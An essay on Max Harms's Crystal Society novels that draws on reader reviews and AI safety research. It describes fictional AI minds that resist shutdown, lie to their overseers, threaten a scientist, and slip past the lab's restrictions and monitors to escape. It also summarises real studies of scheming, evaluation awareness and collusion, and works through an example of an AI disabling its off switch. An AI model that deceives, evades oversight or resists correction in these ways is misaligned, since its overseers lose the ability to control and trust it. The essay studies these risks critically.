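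In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi made the following assumptions. Each member of a group chooses consistently between risky options, by comparing their average utility. The group as a whole does so too. And if every member is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent as well. He showed that the group's goal must then be a weighted sum of the members' goals, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice. For three siblings it would be

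W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃

where each u is one sibling's utility and each w is a fixed weight. If the numbers in the example are utilities and all the weights are 1, then A scores 8 and B scores 5, so the group picks A. If Wiki's weight rises to 2, B scores 8 too and the group has no preference.

The siblings break this pattern because their weights change. In the example, Face gets A on the first day but not on the second, even if what the three siblings want hasn't changed. An outsider would see Body choose A and then B in the same situation. This can be wasteful. Suppose Face has the most weight on Monday and has Body spend hours making friends with Gallo. On Tuesday Safety has the most weight, thinks the friendship is dangerous and has Body avoid her. Face has lost her friend, and Safety has taken a risk for nothing. Both might have preferred to toss a coin on Monday and stick to the result.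 A group with fixed weights would at least have kept Body on one course.

Gallo's belief about obedience amounts to a claim about a fixed weight. In Harsanyi's formula, a very large weight would stay large no matter how many decisions it settled, but Sacrifice's influence shrank each time she used it.

The theorem doesn't specify which weights the siblings should choose or how they could hold one another to that choice. Wiki might accept an equal share today, while he depends on the others to survive, and regret it once he can manage alone. Such an agreement needs some protection for whoever turns out to be weak.

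### What the Advocate prevents

The Advocate stays mostly in the background and gives the parts minimal protection from one another. Goodreads reviewer David Thomas calls it a silent sibling installed to stop the others from ganging up to delete an unpopular member.

An example shows why such a rule matters. Suppose three siblings divide nine units of strength by majority vote and start with three each. Wiki and Dream can vote to split everything between themselves, leaving them with 4.5 each. Vista, who now has nothing, can offer Wiki 6 if he deserts Dream and leaves her the other 3. Wiki and Vista both gain, and Dream then has a reason to make an offer of his own. No division is stable, because some pair could always do better by changing it. This instability means that whoever is losing can hope to recover.

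Deletion ends that hope, because if Wiki and Dream delete Vista after the first vote, she can't tempt either of them away, and they can keep their winnings. The sibling who fears being next will also save its strength for defence instead of using it to help the others. By ruling out joint deletion, the Advocate keeps every loser available as a future partner, a protection Sacrifice did not have.

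The bar on deletion still lets siblings pool their strength against one of their number, put a rival to sleep or keep secrets. The June 2021 reviewer noticed that Dream and Vista team up against Growth and suspected that Growth had brought it on himself, probably by starting all sorts of projects without telling the others once he could use the internet. Daniel Grey, who reviewed the first book in September 2016, complained that it never explains why some of the siblings were malfunctioning. The two reviewers may have been reacting differently to the same trouble. Face, the narrator, can report only what she notices, and the 2021 reviewer liked that her siblings work behind one another's backs in ways she knows nothing about.

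### Why Face became an equal

The same reviewer thought a temporary helper would have served the siblings better than a full partner, but partly explained their choice by noting that the Advocate did not exist yet. If Face had turned out badly, the siblings could have killed her as they killed Sacrifice, so giving her a permanent place was less of a commitment than it would have been later.

The emergency was another reason to make the new sibling strong, because she had to act at once in a matter that none of the others understood. If they had made her weak, any of them could have overruled her when she was right. They could have lent her strength for the crisis and taken it back afterwards, but then she would have known that solving the problem would end her usefulness. That would have given her a reason to keep the scientists slightly worried. She would also have spent much of her time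 managing her siblings, though they had made her to manage people.

These arguments justify giving Face a share of control, but not a permanent one. The siblings were so afraid of the scientists that they paid little attention to what a sibling who loves human esteem would want after the danger had passed. The reviewer adds that once such a sibling exists, creating a similar one with a better Purpose becomes hard and later impossible. Face would have strong reason to oppose a rival who did the same work, and after the Advocate arrives, the others can't join to remove Face before creating a replacement.

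The reviewer also asks why Wiki dislikes lies, since a lie told to Naresh takes nothing away from what Wiki knows. The siblings' economy may explain it. Siblings sell one another information, as Dream's threat shows, and a sibling who wants to know everything is the best customer. He can check only some of what he buys, so a general habit of lying would fill his purchases with errors. That gives him a reason to want honesty inside the android, though it doesn't fully explain why he should mind deceiving the scientists. He may simply understand his own interests less well than a perfect reasoner would.

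### From trade to war

The January 2016 reviewer described the siblings as essentially sociopathic and said they cooperate for economic and game-theoretic reasons. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can make this more exact. Suppose cooperation is worth c to a sibling on each day it lasts. By cheating, the sibling can gain an extra d once, after which nobody will deal with it again. If p is the chance that there will be another day of dealings, then honesty pays when

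p × c / (1 − p) ≥ d

With c at 2 and d at 6, the sibling stays honest as long as p is at least 0.75. In the laboratory, the siblings expect to be stuck with one another for a long time and can't get far alone, so p and c are high and a cheat can't gain much.

Freedom changes all of these numbers, so the peace can fail even if no sibling becomes nastier. A sibling with its own resources gets less out of its partners, so c falls. If c drops to 0.5, p has to be above 0.92. A chance to seize complete control makes d enormous and also lowers p, because a victim may not be around to retaliate.

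The June 2021 reviewer predicted this before reading the sequels, writing that if one of the siblings found more crystals, the siblings would eventually lose any semblance of being one person. The reviewer also guessed that Heart had already revealed the group's presence on a space shuttle, which would make sense for a sibling who cared about people and no longer shared the others' interest in staying hidden.

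By the second book, *Crystal Mentality*, the siblings are openly fighting for control of the body they share. One reviewer, Maja, says the society moves ever closer to all-out war. Another, Timothy, was dissatisfied with the fight. He says readers are in on the scheming in the first book, as in a heist film, but often learn about it afterwards in the second. He suspects leaps in the siblings' technology are the reason. A third reader, writing in November 2025, thought the conflict was well prepared and well executed but would have liked chapters from other siblings' points of view, or more scenes in which Face deals with them directly.

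Timothy's complaint matters because war between good reasoners needs explaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, given that fighting harms both sides and a settlement could have spared them that harm. One of his answers was that each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has a reason to misrepresent it, so they can't agree on what a fair settlement would be. Another was that a side which is growing stronger can't bind itself not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

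Both answers fit the siblings. Growth has secret projects, and his Purpose is to become stronger, so he could hardly make a believable promise to stop. The alien crystals make this worse, because whoever reaches them first would gain enough mental capacity to break any bargain. Secrets also undermine the arrangement described by Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that the members agree on how likely things are. When the siblings drew on the same memories, they could at least start from the same evidence.

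By the third book, Body matters less. Strength is valuable because several siblings want to use one body. A sibling who has copied itself onto other computers, or who can build robots, no longer needs to spend strength for a turn. The siblings fight over the Martian base and the crystal, which they now depend on. The Advocate can't have much control over a copy that runs somewhere else. By the time Face wakes alone, she has the crystal's whole attention without having to spend strength to get it.

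### One AI or many

Harms told 80,000 Hours that he put several minds into one robot because he wanted to know what would happen if different AIs shared a body and were all somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals differed from the ones people would want them to have. When he started writing in 2014, people commonly expected a singleton, a single AI that would use its head start to take over. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published that year, examined at length how the leading project might get too far ahead for anyone to stop it, though it also had a chapter on worlds with many AIs. Harms still considers a singleton a plausible risk, but because several laboratories are now closely matched, he thinks the world may get many different AIs.

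The first novel gives little support to the hope that many AIs would be safer than one because they would keep each other in check. The siblings disagree about almost everything, but they work together very well to keep the scientists from finding out about them. Their rivalry protects humans only by accident, when a sibling such as Heart has something to gain by acting against the others. The balance among them also doesn't last, if the prologue's account of two rival gods is true.

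Researchers have begun to study the same problems in real systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan, Jesse Clifton and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, in which agents want the same thing but fail to achieve it, from conflict and collusion. Collusion is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. The siblings' pretence of being a single mind is a good example of it, and their later war is an example of conflict. The report also lists commitment problems as a cause of such failures, which is Fearon's point about promises.

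In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal, Verona Teo, Juan Vazquez and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a simulated market. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices and trade when the prices meet. Sellers colluded more readily when they could message each other. The degree of collusion also depended on the model and on pressures such as being told that an authority was watching. The siblings have a far better channel than messages, since they share memories and can think together faster than any human could follow.

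*Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a report by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, describes a case closer to the siblings' mixture of trading and betrayal. Several models each ran a simulated vending machine business and could write to their competitors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded the others to fix prices, but it also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and kept the good ones to itself. Nobody had told it to form a cartel, but its instructions were to do whatever it took to make the most money. The test therefore shows how readily it would combine cooperation with sabotage when its orders favoured both, and much less about what it would do without them. The competitors also all had the same goal, whereas the siblings have different goals, which is why Wiki can sell Dream an hour of Body's time and both can come away satisfied.

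## Deceiving the researchers and leaving the laboratory

The siblings trade with one another, cheat one another and eventually go to war, but inside the laboratory they agree to keep the scientists from learning that several minds share the android, that Sacrifice is dead, or that the machine wants to live. Most of what happens in Rome, including their escape, follows from that agreement.

### What holds Socrates in place

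The scientists limit what the android, Socrates, can do, and they also try to shape what it wants. The early chapters mention these restrictions:

| Restriction | What it guards against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Body needs permission to move, and the staff lock it away at night with its sensors off | Presumably accidents and escape on foot | The siblings keep their web connection and can work all night |
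| The siblings can read web pages and search approved sites, but cannot send messages | Contact with people whom the scientists do not supervise | Strangers can still notice what the siblings read |
| A filter on web content | Unsuitable material | Face watches pornography for days |
| A goal thread for obedience and non-violence (Sacrifice) | Disobedience and harm to people | The siblings kill her |
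| No goal thread for survival | Resistance to being switched off | The siblings create Safety |
| The Advocate | The killing of Sacrifice, Wiki suspects | She fights for the latest Sacrifice but cannot save her |
| Diagnostics, deletion of faulty threads and shutdown of the whole system | Faults that persist or spread | Someone has to suspect a fault first |

American soldiers arrive later, and one of them always stands guard in the laboratory. Their orders are to protect Socrates from attackers, and they are not part of this system.

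Dr Slovinsky trusts Sacrifice, the obedience thread, most. He calls it the "three laws", after the rules in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them. At a staff gathering, he orders Socrates to raise its arms. It obeys, and he compares it to a well-trained dog. Sacrifice is already dead by then, and the siblings comply only because none of them has a reason to refuse. Slovinsky would have learned more from an order they disliked, such as helping the staff delete one of them.

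Gallo tells him that the team never built in Asimov's laws. She says an intelligent machine has to weigh values against each other, since a robot that could never risk harming anyone might have to switch itself off for good over a one per cent chance that somebody would stub a toe. She is most afraid of self-preservation, because a machine that valued its own survival might disconnect its ears to avoid hearing orders. She also warns her colleagues not to feel safe just because they can't think of a way out. She compares the team to cryptographers, who have to worry about attacks that nobody has invented yet, but says that a mistake here could end all organic life.

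### Posing as a single mind

The pretence begins with a careless question, shortly before Face wakes. Naresh is pacing and muttering, and one of the siblings remembers that he did the same before the scientists deleted the previous Growth. The new Growth spends strength to have Body ask whether Naresh is going to kill one of them. Naresh answers that a module is only a subprogram and that only people can die. Body replies that it never claimed "I" would die when the team removed a module, because "I" and "we" are different.

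Naresh alerts his colleagues. Gallo hurries in with three muscular students, asks whether the machine has shown hostility or self-preservation, and proposes to disconnect it. According to the memories stored in Body, everyone inside it died the last time the machine was disconnected.

Some of the siblings object to posing as one mind because it would be a lie and would make it harder for the humans to understand and help them. The others spend strength to overrule them. Body then announces, without using the word "I", that it may be able to repair the fault. It starts calling itself "I" only after the supposed repair, and the siblings hope the scientists will take the change for a side effect.

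The siblings still have to explain the question about killing. In a speech written by Dream, Body argues that a machine that wanted to preserve itself would probably not have asked such a dangerous question. It says it was only curious, because the team's tests found several threads that seek knowledge and none devoted to survival. The argument relies on confusing ends with means, since the siblings would want to live even without a thread like Safety. Gallo concedes that this looks like a false alarm but says the machine is always a danger.

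The lie causes trouble again that evening, when Gallo asks Socrates for a status report and Body says that six of its six goal threads are working. When she asks for a list, Body names the threads behind Vista, Wiki, Dream and Growth, then the obedience thread, then a new one that supposedly keeps the rest united. Six is the correct total if the Advocate doesn't count, but the obedience thread is dead, the uniting thread never existed, and Body has left out Safety and Face.

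Gallo finds the answer worse than the original fault, because a machine that can write itself new goals may soon be beyond anyone's control. The same answer encourages Slovinsky. He says people revise their deepest goals all the time, and he sees no reason why Socrates should turn itself into a psychopath when it could turn itself into an angel. Gallo has no way of knowing how close she is to the truth. The siblings created Face that afternoon, though they did not write the goal that worries her.

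### Two people Face wins over

Face gets her first large audience at the gathering, where Gallo has just told the room that Socrates would kill a child to learn something if it calculated that the benefit justified it. Face is less than a day old and still needs Vista's help to recognise a smile. When Body starts to reply and Gallo interrupts, an elderly man tells her to let the robot speak. Vista identifies him as Angelo Vigleone, a member of the board that oversees the project, and guesses from the scientists' expressions that they hadn't expected him to come.

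Face therefore knows that Vigleone has authority over everyone there and has just taken Socrates's side. She wants the people there to think well of Socrates again, so she has Body thank Vigleone by name to show them that Socrates has a powerful friend. Body then says that any of them might do terrible things in extreme circumstances, and that it would kill a child only for something as important as the cure for a plague. Wiki objects, because he would do it to learn a trivial fact if he could get away with it. Face persuades him that he will rarely be strong enough to overrule the others, so the case isn't worth mentioning.

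Finally, Body claims that it really cares about humanity, wonders aloud whether Gallo is a victim of human emotion, and asks how it can help her.

By then Naresh has led Gallo out of the room, so nobody answers for her. She had been shouting, and Body's calm voice makes the suggestion that she is merely upset sound plausible. The offer of help makes Socrates look kind and discredits Gallo. Dr Yan assures Socrates that humans are good at looking after each other, and Vigleone jokes with it and congratulates Yan on his work. But Body has replied only to the example of the child, and has not answered Gallo's warning that the machine might find a way out that nobody in the room could foresee.

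Face is better prepared for Zephyr, the captain of the American soldiers. After a few days and more than sixty hours of studying people, Face can read expressions and search for strangers online. She finds pages Zephyr wrote as a teenager in Wisconsin, mostly about music and school. Vista works out from Zephyr's medals that the captain has served abroad, probably in Africa, and was wounded in combat. Zephyr herself gives the most valuable clue when she remarks that Socrates is the first *person* outside the military to know her rank without being told. Several siblings notice the word at once because none of the scientists has ever called them that.

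Soon afterwards, Dr Bolyai, who leads the control systems team, demands to know why the "American Empire" is taking an interest in the laboratory. Zephyr frowns briefly. Face knows from the news that terrorists destroyed a laboratory in Shanghai two days earlier. She has Body interrupt Vigleone to say so and add that Socrates is relieved the Americans have come.

Face wants the soldiers to like Socrates, and she wants the strength that Safety has offered her. With her remark, she answers Bolyai's hostile question on Zephyr's behalf and assures Zephyr that her mission matters. Zephyr may not get that assurance from her career. Naresh later explains that hardly anyone will notice if Zephyr does well in this post, and that he might have taken it for a punishment if she weren't so enthusiastic. Because Zephyr already treats Socrates as a person, she can easily believe that it is frightened. But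 the interruption annoys Vigleone, and Face makes a note to apologise to him in private.

Face does less well with Naresh when she runs short of strength. She has bought a little time from her siblings to ask him about Gallo, who has been away since the gathering, and she makes Body sound childlike, hoping he will want to help. He suggests following Gallo on Tapestry, but the site requires an email address. Face has only seconds of control left, so she has Body interrupt his explanation to ask what to do. Naresh loses patience and orders Socrates to forget about email, Tapestry and Gallo and to keep to its place in the laboratory.

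### An answer from outside

Slovinsky should have tested this sort of order, because Face has a reason to disobey it. She looks up email while Body is still walking to its next appointment. She then gives the problem to Dream as a riddle, and he works on it for more than three days.

Dream rejects asking for permission because the scientists have probably restricted the connection on purpose, so that Socrates can learn about the world without acting in it. When Dream finds a solution, he announces it to the others with imaginary fireworks. If the siblings could send messages, he says, they could sell their skills and use the money to pay people to do things for them. Face, who had thought only of writing to people, now imagines buying a statue of herself for every city, or paying people to carry a banner reminding everyone to think about her. She admits these are bad ideas but expects to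 have better ones.

Dream plans to use the connection so conspicuously that strangers who run distant websites might notice and reply. With luck, one of them could then build the siblings a proper communication channel. The siblings realize that the scientists might notice too. They have some evidence that the scientists monitor their reading, and Face expects the team to kill them all if it finds out.

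The others pay Face to write the messages, and she considers how each version might go wrong. If she begs for help, the recipient may call the authorities. If she offers a large reward, the message will look like a fraud. If she admits to being a machine, she may frighten people, but if she claims to be human, they will wonder why she is writing to them so strangely. She gets an answer by posing as a web company looking for an engineer.

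They work for eight hours on the first night and complete sixteen messages. Nobody replies the next day, and Face, who can hardly think about anything else, checks about every thirty seconds. At 2:07 a.m. on the second night, she finds an answer from a man who runs an online dictionary. He apologises for his Swahili, says he would rather use English, and asks them to contact him about the prize money by email, which they can't use.

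The siblings investigate him immediately. He is a 23-year-old programmer living in or near Tanzania, he plays a lot of online games, and his pseudonym is a pun on a Chinese soup. Face decides from his profiles, including one on a dating site, that he is probably motivated by fame, sex and money, in that order. Unlike the gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, he doesn't know that there is an AI to release, and he thinks he may have found a job.

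The plan eventually succeeds. Goodreads reviewer David Thomas says the siblings get past the web restrictions before Face creates her dating profiles.

### Strange allies

The siblings next team up with "Ludites terrorists", according to the June 2021 Goodreads review. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, and the name now applies to anyone who opposes new technology, so these are much less likely allies for a robot than the siblings' earlier helpers. A Very Literary Wiki mentions a group called the Aguilas (Spanish for "eagles"), who are probably the same people. It calls most of them dull and groups Zephyr with them, as one of several rebellious types with whom the reviewer has nothing in common.

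The June 2021 reviewer thought the alliance was hilarious. It is a sharp reversal, since Face won Zephyr's sympathy in the corridor by having Socrates say that it was afraid of terrorists who hated technology. But the alliance makes some sense, because people who want to stop the laboratory's work and a machine that wants to leave the laboratory can both gain if the machine disappears. The difficulty is persuading such people not to destroy it. Zephyr's reaction suggests how Face might do this, since someone who sees Socrates as a captive person may want to free it even if she dislikes the people who built it.

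The siblings are still not free after they leave Rome. Thomas says that most of the book is about an AI trying to escape from one form of captivity or another. The June 2021 reviewer mentions a section set in Cuba, which they would have shortened, and later a space shuttle and a space station.

Face first cultivated Zephyr because the siblings needed a bodyguard, but she becomes far more useful than that, and by the third book she is carrying the crystal to safety on Mars. A Very Literary Wiki criticizes her continued importance, arguing for no more conversations between her and the android and many more scenes of the siblings outwitting clever humans.

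### Why readers take the siblings' side

Because Face narrates, readers learn both what Body says and why. By the end of the first chapter, they know more than Naresh could learn from a complete record of Body's words. Early on, Body tells Naresh that it missed the last fourteen minutes of his talk because it was running internal diagnostics. Face explains that the siblings admitted the lapse to avoid confusion but lied about the diagnostics. When Body says it is glad to have caused some alarm, she explains that they chose the word "glad" to sound more human.

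The neuroscientist Hadas Sloin wrote on Goodreads that she loved how the book separates Body's behaviour from the thinking behind it. She thought the same could be true of all of us, though much more so of an AI. This comparison helps to explain why the siblings are sympathetic, because most readers have pretended to be calm in front of someone who had power over them.

Harms also lets readers adopt the siblings' vocabulary before they hear anyone else's. Face calls removing a thread a killing, and by the time Naresh insists that it only means replacing a subprogram, readers know that the old Vista begged for her life. The scientists' precautions then look like threats. Thomas found himself rooting for the AI and was disappointed by every setback, even though some of its actions were cold and calculating.

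Gallo suffers most from having the machine as narrator. She correctly suspects that it wants to survive, is changing itself, would kill a child for knowledge, and could find an escape route her colleagues had missed. But readers meet her as the woman who wants to switch the narrator off, and see her shouting at people who find her tiresome. If she told the story, readers would see a dangerous machine charm its way out of an inspection while her colleagues laughed.

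A reader can hope that Face succeeds and still see the danger, and conclude that Gallo should have been in charge of the web connection. Zachary Jacobi, who enjoyed the first part of the book much more than the rest, recommended it on Goodreads as a tract about how hard an AI might be to contain.

### Should the scientists have noticed?

Kaj Sotala, who has written about the risks of advanced AI, wrote the January 2016 Goodreads review that compared the siblings to sociopaths. His one complaint about the first half was about the first contact with the outside. He thought the method, though not implausible in itself, was so visible that the people monitoring the machine should have caught it, and that they behaved like idiots only because the plot needed them to.

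The story contains more support for his point than he mentions. At the gathering, Marco discovers in front of much of the team that Socrates has been watching pornography, and he asks whether they hadn't installed a filter. Enzo Rana, who manages the web connection, takes Marco aside to discuss it. Anyone responsible for the connection now has good reason to look through the machine's browsing. Yet Face keeps watching pornography, and the siblings later spend two nights flooding distant websites with requests.

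The novel's handling of the diagnostics is even harder to excuse. Naresh persuades Gallo to let Socrates attempt its own repair partly by saying that the team can run diagnostics afterwards. A diagnostic had already exposed an earlier killing of Sacrifice, so another might reveal that she was dead again. The siblings recognise this danger but put off dealing with it, and no diagnostic catches them before the programmer replies.

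Gallo's absence partly explains the lack of checking, because she is the most likely to insist on it. The others are also pleased with their machine. Naresh believes that its worst fault has corrected itself, and Slovinsky thinks that its ability to rewrite its own goals is a sign of health. They may be careless for ordinary human reasons, but they once caught the android escaping and left it paralysed for nineteen days, and they should have learned more from that.

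A Goodreads reviewer called Chris wrote in April 2024 that he was bored by the scores of pages on web protocols and would have been satisfied to read that the siblings had hacked the firewall. He added that the technical passages contradict one another, so they don't succeed as realism either. Cutting the detail would satisfy Chris, but it would make Sotala's objection, that the scientists should have noticed the method, less visible without solving it.

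A real case makes the scientists' inattention easier to believe. In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain* that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. FireEye thought the campaign might have begun that spring. The victims included governments, technology companies and FireEye itself.

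The case shows that security professionals can miss an intrusion for months, which answers part of Sotala's objection. But those intruders took great care to stay hidden, and they did so among the ordinary business of large organisations. The siblings send hundreds of thousands of requests a second for most of the night, from a single machine that a whole team is supposed to be watching. Socrates spends its days learning calculus and answering questions about Goldilocks, so that much traffic ought to stand out.

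### Machines that know they are being tested

The scientists in Rome can usually observe Socrates only when it knows they are examining it. Naresh is sure from Monday's tests that Socrates no longer wishes to survive. An earlier generation of siblings had already shown how unreliable such evidence could be. After killing the second Sacrifice, they did their best to obey as though she were still alive, and for a while nobody could tell.

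Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI studied a similar difficulty in real models. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen, Evgenia Nitishinskaya, Mikita Balesni and colleagues looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. They trained models to reason, before acting, about written principles against such behaviour, then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training, with more than 180 settings in all. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

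That result may be less impressive than it looks, because the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests as alignment tests. The researchers also found causal evidence that covert actions became less common when models had this awareness and more common when they lacked it. The researchers could not rule out that the models improved partly because they thought someone was checking.

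Schoen and colleagues could read some of the models' reasoning, but Naresh has to rely on what Socrates chooses to tell him. He even invites Socrates to describe its inner workings in metaphors, which suits Dream. The siblings have also built walls around their private thoughts to hide their plans from Sacrifice, and they now use the same walls to keep secrets from one another.

In a slightly later study, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Tim Hua, Andrew Qin, Samuel Marks and colleagues tried to make a model act as though nobody were testing it. They first trained it to change its behaviour in a harmless way when it recognised a test, by adding notes about data types to its computer code more often than in ordinary use. They then altered the model's internal activity while it was working, and it behaved as it would in ordinary use, even when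 the text contained a clear sign of a test. Because the researchers had created the awareness themselves, the result does not establish that the method would work on a model that had learned to hide something more serious.

Naresh's team could begin with a simpler check, reading the overnight logs to see what Socrates does when it thinks it is alone. Every night the staff lock Body away and switch off its sensors but leave the web connection running. For several hours nobody talks to the siblings or sets them problems, and they use the time to contact the outside world.

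## Adding a drive to care for people, and Harms's later work on corrigibility

While the siblings wait for answers to their overnight messages, the scientists still believe that Sacrifice, the obedience thread, is alive. Then the board replaces Gallo as ethics supervisor with Myrodyn. On his first day he sends for the android, Socrates, and learns in a single conversation that Sacrifice is dead. His bargain with the siblings leads to the creation of Heart, whose Purpose is to care for people.

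### Myrodyn's bargain

Unlike Naresh, who talks to Socrates as a pupil, Myrodyn talks to it as a machine. He asks whether it would obey an order to bake bread if it knew it would outdo every human baker and put them out of work. Face has Body ask what Myrodyn would do. He refuses to answer and forbids Socrates to ask him anything for the next hour. Then he describes the machine on a walk with a human companion. They come to a puddle, and the companion, who could easily step around it, orders the machine to lie face down so that he can walk over it.

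Face realises that Myrodyn is checking for Sacrifice. She alerts the others, and Safety takes charge of the answers because he can predict Sacrifice far better than Face can. Safety imitates Sacrifice fairly well, but Myrodyn also watches what Body does. He orders Body to switch off its cameras. Body says the cameras are off, but the siblings leave them on, and Body turns to look when Myrodyn throws a mug at the wall. Later, Dream can't resist making a clever reply, phrased as a question, and Myrodyn points out that Socrates has just disobeyed him.

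Face decides to stop pretending. She has Body ask what he will do now that he knows, and his surprise shows that he had not been certain. When his hand moves towards his communicator, she threatens his life. He answers that soldiers surround them and the siblings would have nowhere to run. She then admits that several minds share the android and that they killed the one who told them to obey.

Neither side wants a fight. The siblings expect a repair to kill them all, as earlier repairs killed their predecessors. Myrodyn fears that news of the threat would set off a violent reaction against the machine. He also says he cares about the experiences of every intelligent being, though he values a sibling less than a human and admits that this may be a moral failing. He offers to leave the siblings as they are and add a new thread that wants to help people. In return, he wants their assurance that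 they won't kill the new thread.

A promise would be worthless, and scans would work only while the android was in the scientists' laboratory, where Myrodyn does not expect it to stay. Wiki therefore offers to strengthen the Advocate. The existing version checks frequently for changes to the siblings' goals, but they killed Sacrifice before the Advocate could step in. The siblings will describe the improvements and Myrodyn will install them himself, so he can look for a back door. Each sibling also gains protection from the others, which makes letting them design their own restraints less reckless than it sounds.

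The explanation takes four hours. Myrodyn then has the soldiers move the android to a secure laboratory outside the city. There Naresh joins the secret project with Martin Chase, who leads the work on reasoning, and Chase's assistant, John Kolheim. Sacrifice's crude design appals Myrodyn, and he believes he can build a thread that truly represents human values.

The siblings agree more from fear than conviction. Face notices that Myrodyn is helping them survive while making each of their Purposes harder to achieve. Dream, whom Safety had put to sleep for his clever reply, wakes and asks what he has missed. Growth tells him grimly that he missed the conversation in which they decided the future of their society.

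### One good drive among several

Myrodyn's plan requires only one part of the machine to be good, provided the others can't remove it and it has enough bargaining power to influence what Body does. Heart starts with better protection from the Advocate than Sacrifice had. She can also trade with the other parts because, unlike Sacrifice, she doesn't have to oppose every action that a human hasn't asked for. She could, for example, warn Safety when a scheme would frighten people into attacking.

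The siblings' rules may favour Heart too. The morning after the bargain, they set up an auction for the right to send emails and agree to share each winner's payment equally among the rest, including Vista, who seldom wants to write. Under a rule like that, Heart would earn strength, the siblings' currency, whenever she lost an auction.

Heart could still lose when it matters most. Suppose a scheme would hurt some strangers. Heart would spend 9 units of strength to stop it, but five of her siblings would each spend 2 to carry it out, so together they can outbid her. The strength they spend goes to Heart and the siblings who stayed out of it, while the strangers get nothing. Heart can use her share to win a later auction, but that won't undo the injury.

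The others can also keep information from her. They once hid their plans from Sacrifice behind mental walls, and they still hide things from Myrodyn while he designs her successor. Naresh, with Face's support, persuades him to restore their web connection. They use it to test an email service that a Chinese company has built for them, and they agree to keep the company running it for as long as possible without paying. A sibling who cared about people might well object to this if she knew about it.

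Even with plenty of strength and all the facts, Heart could be mistaken about what caring requires. Myrodyn makes his bread question harder when he asks it again. In the new version, the university gives the order and grows rich from the work, many people lose their livelihoods, and the Red Eagles, the rebels who oppose Socrates, gain support and bring war closer. The siblings can only have Body answer that it doesn't know and needs to think. They are trying to guess what Sacrifice would say, but a machine that sincerely cared would also find the question difficult, because it might bake the bread for the hungry or refuse for the sake of the bakers.

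If Myrodyn's account of human values contains an error, the stronger Advocate will protect that error too. The siblings can't remove the new thread, and the scientists can't easily correct it once the android has left the laboratory.

The opening of the second book shows how hard it is to judge Heart's influence from outside. In *Mentalidad, Trilogía Cristal Libro Dos* (Harms, 2021), the licensed Spanish edition, six human fugitives depend on the android aboard the alien ship. It helps Nathan Daniels to his feet and apologises for giving poor instructions. It also asks everyone not to tread on the black vines, which turn out to be the aliens in charge. Nathan remains uneasy, because the android persuaded the aliens to rescue them but is also the reason they had to flee Earth. He doesn't know that it may be helping him out of Heart's kindness or Face's desire for his esteem, and he couldn't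 tell which from its behaviour.

Adding Heart does not prevent the siblings' war. By the third book, Face, rather than Heart, introduces herself to the Indian technicians as the loving part of the machine.

### What corrigibility means

Myrodyn tries to give the machine a better goal. Corrigibility, the subject Harms went on to research, concerns how a machine treats the people who try to change its goals or switch it off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea to AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015). They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. They required such a system to:

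- tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help with them
- refrain from manipulating or deceiving its programmers
- repair safety measures such as an off switch when they break, or at least report the fault
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems

Harms gave 80,000 Hours the example of the enchanted brooms in *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders them to fetch water, then begs them to stop as the room floods, but they carry on because nothing in their task gives them a reason to listen.

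An ordinary goal-seeker might go further and disable its off switch, as an invented example shows. Suppose an AI values finishing its task at 100 and being off at 0, and it sees a 10 per cent chance that its operators will press the switch. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 90. If it can disable the switch at a loss of 1, it gets 99. It therefore disables the switch, though it doesn't fear death or wish its operators harm.

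Soares and his colleagues examined a way to make the AI indifferent to being switched off by adding a correction to its goal. In the example, the AI would also receive 100 if the operators switched it off, so it would only lose 1 by disabling the switch. But the correction has to be accurate. If it is 80, the AI loses 2 on average by leaving the switch working, so disabling it is still worthwhile. If it is 120, the AI gains by being switched off, and Harms points out that it might behave alarmingly to make the operators press the switch. Even at exactly 100, the AI has no reason to give up 1 to repair a broken switch. Soares and his colleagues did not consider the problem solved.

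Harms defines corrigibility more broadly. A corrigible AI keeps its "principal", his term for the people it works for, in charge even when it becomes more powerful than they are. The principal understands what is happening, can intervene and can fix the AI's mistakes. As well as being willing to shut down, the AI should see itself as possibly flawed and help people find its flaws.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

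Harms says that he started thinking about corrigibility again in 2022 and 2023, for "random incidental reasons". His proposal addresses a difficulty that also appears in Heart's story, but that is no evidence that one led to the other. He published it in June 2024 as a series of online essays under the name Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can't yet give an AI exactly the goal they intend, so they need to be able to correct it afterwards.
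2. An AI that cares about anything else has a reason to resist, because correction might stop it getting what it wants. Harms thinks this is largely why the earlier shutdown research failed. The researchers gave the AI a task, such as making the world good, and then tried to make it accept being switched off as well.
3. An AI that cares only about being corrigible has no rival goal to protect, so the conflict disappears.
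4. It would still be useful, because obedience follows from corrigibility. Harms imagines telling such an AI that he made a mistake when he built it, because he really wanted one that was perfectly corrigible and also ordered him lunch. The AI wants to help him correct its flaws, so it orders lunch.
5. Corrigibility is one simple idea that people can recognise in many situations, so developers can train an AI to follow it. They could show a model recordings of a corrigible agent at work and reward it for predicting what the agent does next.
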